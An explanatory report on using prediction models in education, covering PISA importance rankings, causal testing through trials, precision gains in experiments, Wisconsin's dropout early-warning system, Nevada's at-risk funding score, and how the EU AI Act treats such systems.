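When inputs overlap, the way a model divides importance among them is arbitrary. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, $x$. One model uses only the first input and predicts $500 + 20x$. Another uses both and predicts $500 + 10x + 10x$. The two models make identical predictions for every student, but the first input looks twice as important in the first model as in the second.

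The PISA models had many overlapping inputs. They included the OECD's index of socioeconomic status as well as parents' education and home possessions, which the OECD uses to calculate the index. Mother's education, father's education and the higher of the two were separate inputs. Parents' education ranked only midway in importance, and Liu and Dai suggest that the index had already captured most of its information. A ministry that looked only at the ranking might wrongly conclude that parents' education hardly matters.

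Liu and Dai say that overlap is not a concern for tree-based models. That is broadly true of the models' predictions but not of their importance rankings. Reporting a single combined importance for all the family measures would avoid much of the problem.

An input can help a model predict scores without affecting them. Motivated students may study for longer and learn more from each hour. In that case, the link between learning time and scores would overstate how much an extra hour would help other students.

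A variable's importance can also understate its effect. If every school taught exactly four hours of mathematics a week, teaching time would have no importance because it would be the same for every student, but cutting it to two hours would probably still lower scores. Liu and Dai offer a similar explanation for why learning time ranked lower in Finland and the United States, where it may vary less.

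Sometimes the outcome influences the input. Students who found the PISA test too hard may have given up, and those who thought they had done badly may have understated how hard they tried. Liu and Dai write that students who tried harder tended to score higher "independent of their underlying ability", but none of their 24 inputs measured ability. A sense of belonging at school may raise scores, but good marks may also help a student feel that they belong.

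Something helpful can look harmful when students receive it because their scores are low. If schools give extra lessons to struggling students, the students with the most lessons may have the lowest scores.

### Where the PISA study's advice goes beyond its evidence

Liu and Dai acknowledge much of this. They caution that their models do not prove causes, give the example of motivated students who study longer, and call for trials. Elsewhere they are less careful, saying their results indicate that "closing SES gaps would likely yield significant improvements in overall achievement" (SES is socioeconomic status). The models show that poorer students tend to score lower, but not how much scores would rise if a government gave those students' families more money or their schools more teachers. These policies could have different effects.

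The study also recommends programmes that encourage a growth mindset, the belief that ability can develop with effort, citing its finding that effort predicted scores. But that finding was about how hard students tried on one test, and none of the inputs measured growth mindset.

Better evidence for growth-mindset programmes comes from *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* (2019), in which Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned American ninth-graders to an online course on growth mindset or to a comparison course. The growth-mindset course raised the grades of lower-achieving students by an average of 0.10 grade points. That is a small gain, but the course took less than an hour.

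A risk factor can help locate low scores even if it doesn't cause them. For example, a ministry can use parents' education to help identify which districts need more money without believing that it could or should try to change parents' education.

### How to test whether a risk factor is a cause

A risk factor has to become a specific hypothesis before anyone can test it. For example, the pattern that students with more learning time score higher could become the hypothesis that an extra hour of mathematics lessons each week for a year will raise scores by 5 points. A school system can test this by choosing at random which students or schools get the extra hour and comparing their later scores with the others'. When a trial is impractical, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which an accident of timing or an administrative rule gives some students more of something than similar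 students get.

*The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (2015), by Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues, tested whether time in school raises scores. Young Swedish men took tests for military service on nearly random dates, so some had spent more days in school than others of the same age. Ten extra school days raised scores on tests of vocabulary and technical comprehension by about 1 percent of an SD, while extra days outside school made almost no difference. At that rate, 180 school days would add about 18 points on a scale with an SD of 100. The tests did not cover school mathematics, so the result supports the idea that teaching time matters but doesn't measure the effect of an extra mathematics lesson.

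In *Do Differences in Schools' Instruction Time Explain International Achievement Gaps?* (2015), Victor Lavy used 2006 PISA data to compare each student's scores in subjects with different amounts of teaching time. This removes the influence of anything that affects a student equally in every subject, such as general motivation. An extra hour of teaching a week was associated with a gain of about 6 points in richer countries, much less than a simple comparison between students suggested.

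The PISA inputs included whether students had a computer for schoolwork. Technology at home was a fairly important predictor in some countries, and Liu and Dai suggest that digital access may therefore matter for learning. However, *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren* (Fairlie and Robinson, 2013) reports an experiment that gave free computers to a random half of 1,123 Californian students who had none at home. It found no effect on grades or test scores.

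A larger trial in Peru had a similar result. Cristia and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied more than 300 rural primary schools, some of which had received a laptop for nearly every pupil. After 15 months, the effect on mathematics and language scores was 0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about ±0.11 SD. Families who buy a computer probably differ from other families in ways that a free laptop doesn't change. Neither trial rules out benefits from good teaching software, since both tested only access to a computer.

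### How predictions make trials more precise

Trials need many students because chance differences between the groups can hide a real effect. Suppose 1,000 students take part, half of them get extra lessons, and scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. The estimated effect then has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the trial could easily miss a true gain of 10 points.

A prediction model can remove some of this chance variation. Researchers predict each student's score from information collected before the trial, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. In this invented example, the group with extra lessons happened to contain slightly stronger students:

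| Group | Average score | Average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra lessons | 511 | 502 | +9 |
| No extra lessons | 499 | 498 | +1 |
| Gap between groups | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The unadjusted estimate of the effect is 12 points and the adjusted estimate is 8. With an R² of one third, the adjustment removes a third of the variance in the estimate and cuts its standard error from 6.3 to 5.2 points. Without the predictions, the trial would need 1,500 students to be as precise.

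The model doesn't have to be fair or even well calibrated for this to work. Gagnon-Bartsch, Sales and colleagues (2021), in *Precise unbiased estimation in randomized experiments using auxiliary observational data*, prove that the estimate stays unbiased however wrong the predictions are, provided they do not depend on who received the treatment. If each student has a probability $p$ of treatment, the estimated effect is:

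$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i U_i\,(Y_i - \hat{m}_i), \quad U_i = \begin{cases} 1/p & \text{if treated} \\ -1/(1-p) & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the student's score and $\hat{m}_i$ is the prediction. The average value of $U_i$ is $p \times 1/p - (1-p) \times 1/(1-p)$, which is zero, so the predictions add nothing to the estimate on average. Suppose a model predicts 50 points too low for every poor student. Random assignment tends to put equal shares of poor students in both groups, so the errors tend to cancel out when the groups are compared. Bad predictions can make the estimate less precise, but the researchers' preferred method guards against this by giving the predictions little weight when they don't help.

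### How much precision researchers have gained

The benefit depends on how well the predictions work for the students in the trial. Siegfried, Senn and Hothorn (2021), in *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials*, derive a formula for the sample a trial needs. If the best possible model would explain a share $s$ of the variance, and the actual model's predictions have a correlation $q$ with that model's, the required number of participants falls from $n$ to:

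$$(1 - s\,q^2) \times n$$

If $s$ is one third and $q$ is a perfect 1, the trial needs 67 percent of the original sample. If $q$ is only 0.8 because the model had too little training data or the patterns have since changed, the trial needs 79 percent. If $q$ is 0.6, it needs 88 percent, and the saving may not be worth the effort.

The quantity $sq^2$ is the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes in the trial. A model that predicts 50 points too high for everyone can have a poor R² and still be just as useful for adjustment, so Siegfried and colleagues warn that a model's R² on new data can understate the benefit. In their example, a model explained at most 36 percent of the variance in how quickly patients with a muscle-wasting disease climbed four stairs. By the usual calculation, adjustment would leave 64 percent of the variance in a trial's estimate, but the true figure could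 be lower.

Education trials have produced gains of roughly this size. Sales, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2023), in *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests*, analysed 68 experiments on ASSISTments, an online platform for homework and classwork. The experiments involved 38,035 students and allowed 227 comparisons between teaching methods. They trained neural networks on records from another 193,218 students who had done similar work but hadn't taken part. Using the predictions improved precision as much as adding about 20 percent more students would have on average, and 50 to 80 percent more in some comparisons. By the formula, these gains correspond to squared correlations of about 0.17 on average and 0.33 to 0.44 in the best cases.

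Sales and colleagues also trained a model on a group that they believed consisted mostly of white and Asian boys, then used it in experiments on students who were mostly from other groups. The predictions still made the experiments' estimates more precise. Such a model would be a poor choice for selecting students, but random assignment keeps its errors from biasing the result of a trial.

Evidence from medical trials suggests smaller gains. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, reanalysed 50 health trials with 29,094 participants. Adjusting for characteristics measured at the start reduced the variance of the estimated effect by a median of 13.3 percent for continuous outcomes, about the same as adding 15 percent more participants. For yes-or-no outcomes, the median reduction was 4.6 percent. Machine learning did no better than simple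 regression with a few well-chosen characteristics. However, these methods were trained mostly on the trials' own participants, and Shao and colleagues did not test models trained on large outside data sets like the one from ASSISTments.

A model's predictions also add less when a trial already has scores from a good earlier test. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) used data on 19,053 students from a trial of an algebra curriculum. A language model was given descriptions of two students at a time and asked which one would score higher. The students had taken an algebra test before the trial, and adding the model's answers to those scores and other information improved precision only as much as adding 3 percent more students would have.

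The language model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old, so a current model might do better. But Lowe and colleagues point out that a language model's training data may include a published trial's results. The model's predictions could then depend on who received the treatment, and the guarantee against bias would no longer hold.

### Estimating scores in a region that did not take the test

Models can also estimate an average where nobody has measured it. In 2015, students throughout Belgium took the main PISA tests, but only Dutch-speaking Flanders participated in an optional assessment of financial literacy. Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, trained a model on 5,675 Flemish students and used it to predict the missing scores of 3,976 students in Wallonia (here, the French- and German-speaking school systems).

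The model added together many small decision trees. Its inputs included mathematics and reading scores, each of which correlated at about 0.8 with financial literacy scores in Flanders. It explained 73 percent of the variance in financial literacy scores there, probably far more than a model based on background alone would. Even so, the 95 percent interval for one student was about ±112 points.

The average prediction was 517 points for Wallonia and 541 for Flanders. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues describe the gap as roughly half a year of schooling, using an OECD rule of thumb that 40 points equal one year.

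If prediction errors were independent, the Walloon average would have a standard error of only about 1 point. A shared bias is a much larger risk. The method assumes that students with the same inputs have the same expected financial literacy in either region. If Flemish schools teach more about money, for example, the predictions for Wallonia will be too high.

Nobody can check this assumption directly without Walloon scores, so the researchers tried the method on mathematics and reading, which students in both regions had taken. A model trained on Flemish students predicted Walloon mathematics scores with an R² of 0.67 and an average error of 41 points. A model trained on Walloon students reached 0.77 and 35 points. For reading, the average errors were 41 and 38 points. (The R² of 0.87 that they report for the Flemish reading model doesn't match their other figures, which imply about 0.70.)

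The researchers also gave more weight in training to Flemish students who resembled Walloon students. This made the mathematics and reading predictions slightly worse and changed the estimated Walloon average for financial literacy by only about 1 point.

These checks show that the method works fairly well for individual students, but the main result is a regional average. The researchers could have compared the average predicted mathematics score in Wallonia with the actual average of 495, but they don't report doing so. Their figures do allow a rough upper limit on the bias. The typical squared error in mathematics was 2,667 for the Flemish model and 1,887 for the Walloon one. If a shared bias caused the whole difference of 780, that bias would be √780, or about 28 points, which is larger than the estimated gap in financial literacy between the regions. The true bias could also be close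 to zero.

Policymakers may care more about how many students lack basic skills than about the average score. The OECD sets the baseline for financial literacy at 400 points. Counting the students with predictions below 400 would underestimate how many actually score below it, because predictions vary less than actual scores. If scores followed a bell curve, about 11 percent of Walloon predictions would be below 400, but accounting for the model's typical error of 58 points would raise the estimated share of students below 400 to about 15 percent.

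Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues also looked for the characteristics that go with very low predictions. In Wallonia, mother's education helped separate students with low predictions from the rest. But the model had learned how mother's education relates to financial literacy entirely from Flemish students, so this result is not evidence of how the two are related in Wallonia. Giving the financial-literacy test to about 400 Walloon students, each from a different school, would provide that evidence and measure the bias in the regional average to within about 6 points.

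## Using predictions to direct money and help

Schools often accept weaker predictions for directing help than for selecting students, because giving tutoring or money to a student who would have managed without it seems harmless. But there is little evidence that flagging students is enough to change their results. In one large American trial, early warning systems reduced absence and course failure within a year. A study of Wisconsin's system, which ran for more than a decade, could not establish whether it raised graduation rates. When a model explains about a third of the variance, expanding help to more students usually reaches more of those in need than improving the model by a similar amount.

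### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction began predicting which middle-school students would finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system, known as DEWS, in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. DEWS used more than 40 facts about each student and their school, such as test scores, race, family income and school size. The department trained new models every year on the five latest cohorts whose graduation results it knew. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 therefore learned from students who had been in eighth grade five to nine years earlier.

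School staff saw a risk label for each student and an estimated probability of graduating on time. To set the label, the system put a margin around the probability, usually 3 percentage points either way. It labeled students high risk if the whole range was below 78.5 percent, low risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. The department advised schools to deal with high-risk students first but let the schools decide what help to give.

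Perdomo and colleagues had graduation results for about 215,000 students who had received a prediction in eighth grade. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from their rounded percentages.

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time | Graduates per 1,000 students | Non-graduates per 1,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | 70% | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% | 50 | 10 |
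| Low risk | 83% | 97% | 805 | 25 |

About 70 percent of the students labeled high-risk graduated on time, but about half of the students who did not graduate on time had been labeled high-risk. The c-statistic was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 estimated in an early study of the system.

The scores were much too low as probabilities of graduating. White students with a score of about 35 percent, for instance, graduated about 80 percent of the time. Students with higher scores still graduated more often, so the ranking was still useful, but a counsellor who took the number literally would have been far too pessimistic.

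### Whether the label raised graduation

To estimate the effect of the high-risk label, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just below the cutoff with students just above it. These students are almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff can be attributed to the label and whatever help it brought. The comparison included only students within 1 percentage point of the cutoff, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year.

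Labeling students high risk instead of moderate risk raised their graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labeling them moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

The first comparison included only 1,888 students. By the usual calculation, a study this precise would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect were nearly 10 points or more. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) described an earlier draft of the study as finding that DEWS had no effect on students it labelled high-risk. The published figures are consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one.

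The method also measures the label's effect only on students near the cutoff, so a student with a score of 20 percent may have gained more or less. And a label can only help if staff act on it. About a third of districts did not regularly look at the scores, and educators who used them told The Markup they had received little training on how the system produced the scores.

### False alarms by race

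The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, also examined the system's errors by race. Its main article, Todd Feathers's *False Alarm* (2023), used the department's own analysis to report that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The department replied that the analysis was not racist. It said the mathematics reflected a racist society and school system, which was why the department needed such tools.

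The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), by two students, puts the share of wrong predictions at nearly three-quarters. That figure is close to the 70 percent in the table, but it can only apply to predictions that a student would not graduate. Most predictions were that a student would graduate, and nearly all of those were right.

Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite racial bias. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80 percent, White students had scores of about 35 percent and other students about 60 percent. Both scores are low enough for a high-risk label, but a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would reach the White students before the others, who were at equal risk.

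Both findings can be true, as they were for the course model in Virginia, because the analyses measured different things. The Markup's 42-point gap is probably the difference between groups in the share of eventual graduates whom the system flagged. Perdomo and colleagues compared students with the same chance of graduating. Their result matters more to a school deciding whom to help first, while The Markup's matters more to a student who was wrongly flagged.

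The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, it called this a pause while it explored tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

### What randomised trials have found

Wisconsin introduced its system everywhere at once, which left no schools without it for comparison. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial with a comparison group, covering 73 high schools in three Midwestern states and about 38,000 students. Roughly half of the schools, chosen at random, adopted an early warning system.

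After one year, 10 percent of students in those schools were chronically absent, compared with 14 percent in the other schools, according to the trial's report, *Getting Students on Track for Graduation* (Faria and others, 2017). The share who had failed at least one course was 21 percent, compared with 26 percent. The trial found no clear effect on suspensions or on the share of students with low grade averages, and it was too short to measure graduation. Perdomo and colleagues mention only the effect on absence in their summary, while *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the effects on both absence and course failure.

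The system in that trial flagged students by simple cutoffs, such as missing a tenth of school time or failing a course. The trial therefore shows that a list of students who are already visibly in trouble can be useful, but not that a machine-learning forecast would be more useful.

Perdomo and colleagues report that a second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. At a large Dutch university, Plak and others (2022) tested a system that gave counsellors a risk score for each first-year student. The system correctly identified students at risk, but it did not reduce dropout or improve students' results. Bowers (2025), in *Data Science in Education Administration, Policy, and Practice*, cites a series of large American studies, some of them randomised, that found little relationship between schools' use of data systems and how well their students did.

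The best result comes from Georgia State University. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that data-driven advising raised the graduation rate there by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. Georgia State was one of 11 universities in the trial and already had a reputation for this kind of work, so the result may not be typical. Its students also got a good deal of extra help from human advisers, so the trial can't show how much the predictions contributed.

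For *Lost in Translation* (2022), researchers interviewed 15 education experts about published machine-learning projects in their field. All 15 raised problems outside the model. One of the two main gaps was between making a prediction and doing something useful with it. For example, a counsellor can't tell from a risk score of 60 percent whether the student needs a maths tutor, a bus pass or a doctor.

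### Helping more students or predicting better

A school with spare money could pay for more tutoring places or for a more accurate way to choose which students get them. The formula from Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, used earlier to count how many of the bottom fifth a selection finds, can compare the two options.

Take 1,000 students, 200 of whom will score in the bottom fifth. The model has an R² of one third, and the school has 200 places:

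| Option | Students helped | Bottom-fifth students reached | Share of the bottom fifth | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model, 200 places | 200 | 96 | 48% | 104 |
| Present model, 400 places | 400 | 148 | 74% | 252 |
| R² raised to 0.53, 200 places | 200 | 117 | 59% | 83 |

The second and third options are equal steps, in the sense that one raises the share of students helped by 0.2 and the other raises R² by 0.2. The extra places reach 52 more students in the bottom fifth, and the better model reaches 21 more. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the ratio between these gains the prediction-access ratio:

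$$\frac{\text{gain from more places}}{\text{gain from better prediction}} = \frac{148 - 96}{117 - 96} \approx 2.5$$

To match the 74 percent while still helping only 200 students, a school would need a model with an R² of about 0.8.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that, for small and equal steps, adding places is at least as good as improving prediction when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3 and 50 percent of the population, and the programme has no more places than there are people in that group. Adding places helps most when a programme has very few. The ratio falls below 1, meaning better prediction helps more, near the two extremes mentioned earlier, where the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation.

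In data on German jobseekers, a program trying to reach three-quarters of the people with the longest spells of unemployment would have had to screen a share of the population about 25 percentage points larger than the target group's share. A decision tree four questions deep, small enough to print on one sheet of paper, found only 1 to 8 percent fewer members of the target group than the CatBoost model did.

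Costs can reverse the conclusion. In the example, more places are the better buy only if they cost less than 2.5 times as much as improving the model. Suppose a place costs $500. For one school, 200 extra places cost $100,000, so improving the model is the better buy only if it costs less than about $40,000. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so giving places to another fifth of a grade would cost $6.5 million a year, and improving the model would be the better buy if it cost less than $2.6 million a year. If the state already holds students' recent marks and has left them out of the model, adding them would cost far less than that. But if nobody has the data needed to raise R² to 0.53, the only choice is whether to pay for more places.

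The calculation also leaves out any harm from false alarms beyond the places they take up. In the second option, 252 of the 400 students helped are not in the bottom fifth.

### Nevada's graduation score and school funding

Nevada instead concentrated more money on far fewer pupils. It was the first American state to use a machine-learning score in its school funding formula, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation WestEd.

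Nevada used to count every pupil who qualified for free or reduced-price school meals as at risk. A 2023 law changed the definition to the fifth of pupils who most need help to graduate. To identify them, the state uses a score from Infinite Campus, the company that supplies its student records software. The score runs from 50 to 150 and is based on about 70 facts about each pupil's marks, attendance, behaviour and home life. Pupils with scores in the lowest fifth count as at risk, and in the 2025 budget year districts received $3,294 for each of them on top of the basic $9,414. Districts do not receive this extra money for pupils who also qualify for special education or English-learner funding, which pays more.

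Figures from the Nevada Department of Education show how much the change did. (The amounts per pupil are calculated from the other two columns.)

| | Pupils funded as at risk | Total at-risk funding | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023–24 | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024–25 | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

Total funding tripled while the number of pupils fell by more than three-quarters. If Nevada had spread the new total over all the pupils it used to count, the funding would have come to about $730 per pupil. That might pay for very little, so there is a reasonable case for concentrating the money on fewer pupils.

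Schools with many poor pupils but few low scores lost out on money. Educate Nevada Now (2024), a group that campaigns for school funding, told the state's funding commission about a school where every pupil qualified for free or reduced-price meals but only one counted as at risk. At another school, with about 2,000 pupils, only 45 counted as at risk, although benefit records showed that around 1,300 came from poor families. That school had to cut its budget by several million dollars. The group chose these examples to make its case, and some of the pupils not counted as at risk may have brought in money under another category.

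District totals also became less predictable. Funding for Washoe County, which includes Reno, rose from $4.3 million to $15.4 million and then fell to $10.4 million the following year.

Tanner and colleagues found that 47 percent of the 63,047 pupils who counted as at risk in 2022–23 no longer did a year later. That includes 27 percent who lost the status because their score changed, 17 percent who left Nevada's public schools, and 3 percent who moved to another funding category. Under direct certification, which counts pupils whose families receive certain benefits, only 12 percent would have lost the status because their eligibility changed.

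Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* calls this "Punishing Success", because pupils who improve with the extra help lose the money that paid for it. The extra help could explain some of the changes, but many would happen anyway. Among pupils who stayed in Nevada and in the same funding category, about a third left the lowest fifth. The selection formula gives that share when the correlation between one year's scores and the next year's is about 0.82, so many pupils cross a sharp cutoff even when scores are fairly stable.

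The score picks out pupils who are struggling at school. Of those it classifies as at risk, 60 percent were at the lowest of four levels in English, compared with 26 percent of other pupils. It classifies 46 percent of Black pupils, 23 percent of Hispanic pupils and 9 percent of White pupils as at risk. But Tanner and colleagues assumed that the score accurately predicts graduation. They call it a more precise way to target money than poverty, and that claim depends on the assumption. A proper test would compare earlier pupils' scores with whether they graduated.

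Because Nevada fixes the share of pupils it counts as at risk at a fifth, that share would stay the same if every pupil became more likely to graduate, or if half of them were in serious difficulty. Improving the score could not solve this problem.

The formula is also hard to check. In January 2025, a lawmaker objected to the state's use of what Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* describes as a secret algorithm. Its inputs include changes of address and immigrant status. Principals told the Guinn Center, a research group that reviewed the formula, that they did not know its factors. Some may therefore not have been recording the information that would bring their schools money, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*. Knight, an education finance researcher quoted by Education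 Week (2024), argues that the public must understand a funding model to support it.

Nevada has discussed changes for more than two years without settling on one. The state's funding commission voted in March 2024 to take the fixed fifth out of the law. In September 2025 the State Board of Education was reviewing other measures, including chronic absence and direct certification, according to minutes of the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025). In March 2026 consultants advised the commission to consider the yearly swings when discussing the definition. Slides from the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2026) show that the fifth was still in the law that May and list its removal as a possible bill. Hernandez (2026), in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*, reported in November that officials were proposing other changes to the formula to steady funding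 for districts losing pupils. The legislature next meets in regular session in 2027.

Direct certification would identify a group whose membership changes more slowly, but it would cover roughly 150,000 pupils. If the total stayed at $200 million, that would be about $1,300 per pupil. The state would have to choose between giving more for each pupil selected by a score, some of them wrongly, and giving less for each pupil in this wider group.

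### Helping schools instead of students

A government can avoid much of this by giving help to whole schools. Perdomo and colleagues tested how much Wisconsin would lose by doing so. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on school and district facts, such as average test scores and local incomes. They used each model to pick the 11 percent of students at greatest risk from about 40,000 who were not in the training data.

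Of the students the full model picked, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those the school-and-district model picked. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the two models would be equally good for targeting help. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it benefits students with a 68 percent chance as much as those with a 61 percent chance.

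The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Each model selects about 4,400 students. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, both selections produce 220 extra graduates. If help instead prevents one in eight of the failures to graduate that would otherwise have happened, the full model's selection produces about 215 extra graduates and the school-based selection about 176. The school-based selection could also produce more graduates than the full model's, because students in the school-based group attended more often and had better test scores, so they may have been easier to help. Nobody has measured which of these is right for Wisconsin.

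School-level targeting worked nearly as well there because the state's schools are so unequal. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all students who leave without a diploma. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying their result to places with a different social geography.

*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of directing help to people in units such as schools or neighbourhoods. A planner can either predict each person's need or help the units with the worst averages. In the model, individual prediction does better only when the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. When inequality between schools is high, most people in need are in a few schools, and a small budget runs out before it has helped them all.

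In the running example, targeting whole schools works better when scores differ more between schools. If differences between schools account for a third of the variance in scores, helping everyone in the lowest-scoring schools, up to a fifth of all students, would reach about 48 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth of students. An individual model with an R² of one third would reach the same share. If schools account for only a tenth of the variance, targeting schools would reach 34 percent, and the individual model would be clearly better.

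Nevada appears to be somewhere in between. Schools with the state's lowest rating teach 23 percent of its pupils and 39 percent of those classified as at risk by the graduation score. Giving money only to those schools would miss most at-risk pupils. However, Tanner and colleagues found that the support Nevada already gives such schools has generally improved results in mathematics and English, particularly in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The gains were somewhat smaller for at-risk pupils than for their schoolmates.

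Whether to target schools or individual students also depends on the type of help. Smaller classes or a better building can only go to a school, and students there can benefit without being labeled. One-to-one tutoring goes to particular students, so someone has to choose them even in a school that everyone agrees is in need. A low-scoring student in a high-scoring school is the hardest case. In Wisconsin, the full model estimated that about a tenth of students had less than a 90 percent chance of graduating, but the school-based model did not flag them. Their schools had fewer students in difficulty, so staff may have had more time for them.

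### Whether false alarms are harmless

When places are limited, a false alarm takes a place from another student who needed it. It may also harm the flagged student if the label discourages them or lowers their teachers' expectations.

Students in Wisconsin told The Markup that the high-risk label was stigmatising and discouraging. In *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*, two founders of their school's first Black Student Union wrote that such labels hurt. They learned about the system only when a reporter contacted them, so it can't have discouraged them before that. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that predicting dropout stigmatises students however accurate the system is. None of these sources measures how often labels change what students do.

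In the best-known experiment on teachers' expectations, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian elementary school that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were about to make unusual progress (*Pygmalion in the Classroom*, 1968). The youngest of these pupils gained more on an IQ test than their classmates did, but older pupils showed little sign of an effect, and critics disputed the measurements. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) combined the results of 18 such experiments and found that the effect nearly disappeared when teachers had known their pupils for more than about two weeks before hearing the false information.

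That suggests a risk score would do the most harm when a student starts at a new school and teachers know little else about them. Counsellors in Wisconsin mainly used the scores at that point, to sort students entering ninth grade. However, most of these experiments gave teachers favourable information about students, and unfavourable information may have a different effect.

Labels can also affect students' ambitions. Papay, Murnane and Willett (2016) studied state tests in Massachusetts, where students receive a score and a label such as "proficient". Poor urban students just above a cutoff were more likely to go to college than those just below it, even where the label had no official consequences. The students had nearly identical scores, so the difference probably came from how they or their families interpreted the label.

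The only direct evidence on the DEWS label is the comparison at the cutoff, and it is somewhat reassuring. The estimated effect on graduation was positive, and the confidence interval makes a loss of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely. However, the estimate combines the effects of the label and any help that came with it, so useful tutoring could have offset some discouragement. It is also weak evidence about students who didn't need help, because it averages them with the roughly one in five students near the cutoff who were at real risk of not graduating on time.

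Help can sometimes harm the people who receive it. The remedial English courses in the community-college trials seem to have held students back. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, researchers tossed a coin to decide which boy in each of several hundred similar pairs would get years of counselling, tutoring and summer camps. When Joan McCord traced the men some 30 years later, those who had received the help had done worse on several measures, including alcoholism and repeat offending. Most support programmes do no such damage, but the example is a reason to test a programme rather than assume that it will at worst waste money.

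False alarms are likely to do the least harm when most students would welcome the help, it adds to normal lessons, and it can be offered without saying why a student was chosen. For example, a teacher can offer a place at a homework club without mentioning a risk score. Moving a student to a slower class is likely to do more harm, because everyone can see the move and it replaces the student's normal lessons.

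### When police use school data

When a school collects risk data to help students, other agencies may use it too. In November 2020 the Tampa Bay Times reported that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of schoolchildren it thought might become criminals. The office combined the school district's records of grades, attendance and discipline with child-welfare records. A D or an F could count against a child, and so could witnessing violence at home. About 420 students were on the list, and the office did not tell them or their parents.

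These are much the same facts that early warning systems use to decide who needs a tutor. The sheriff's office said it also wanted to help, by having school officers offer mentoring and support. But children on the list had no way to challenge it, and being known to the police as a likely offender can harm a child far more than an unnecessary place in a homework club.

Most students on such a list would also be false alarms, because few children become serious offenders. Suppose police try to find the 2 percent of students who will get into the most trouble by listing the 2 percent with the highest predicted risk. With an R² of one third and bell-shaped risks, about 78 of every 100 students listed would not be in the group police were trying to find.

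In 2021 the US Department of Education began investigating whether the school district had broken federal privacy law by sharing the records. The district and the sheriff changed their agreement that year, ending the officers' access to students' grades.

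## What law and testing standards require

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main American testing standards set a minimum R² for decisions about students. Under both, whoever supplies or uses a score should show that it suits the decision and report its errors. The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for education from August 2026 to December 2027, but under EU data protection law, a decision can already count as automated if the person who signs it largely follows a score.

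### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk, and the EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists four such uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or training course, or which one they go to
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the results steer their later teaching
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or will be able to reach
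- detecting cheating in tests.

A model that allocates places at selective institutions falls under the first use, and one that sorts pupils into academic tracks probably falls under the third. Early warning systems are harder to classify. One that only prompts a teacher to offer optional tutoring may not be on the list.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human decision. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. A model that predicts a student's test scores profiles that student, so the exemption does not cover it.

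The Act might not cover a simpler formula at all. Its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude very simple predictions, such as always predicting a past average. Ofqual's 2020 formula, most of which a person could work through by hand, might not have counted as AI.

The EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy (European Commission, *Article 15*). Suppliers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which accuracy measures they used. According to the Act's preamble, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

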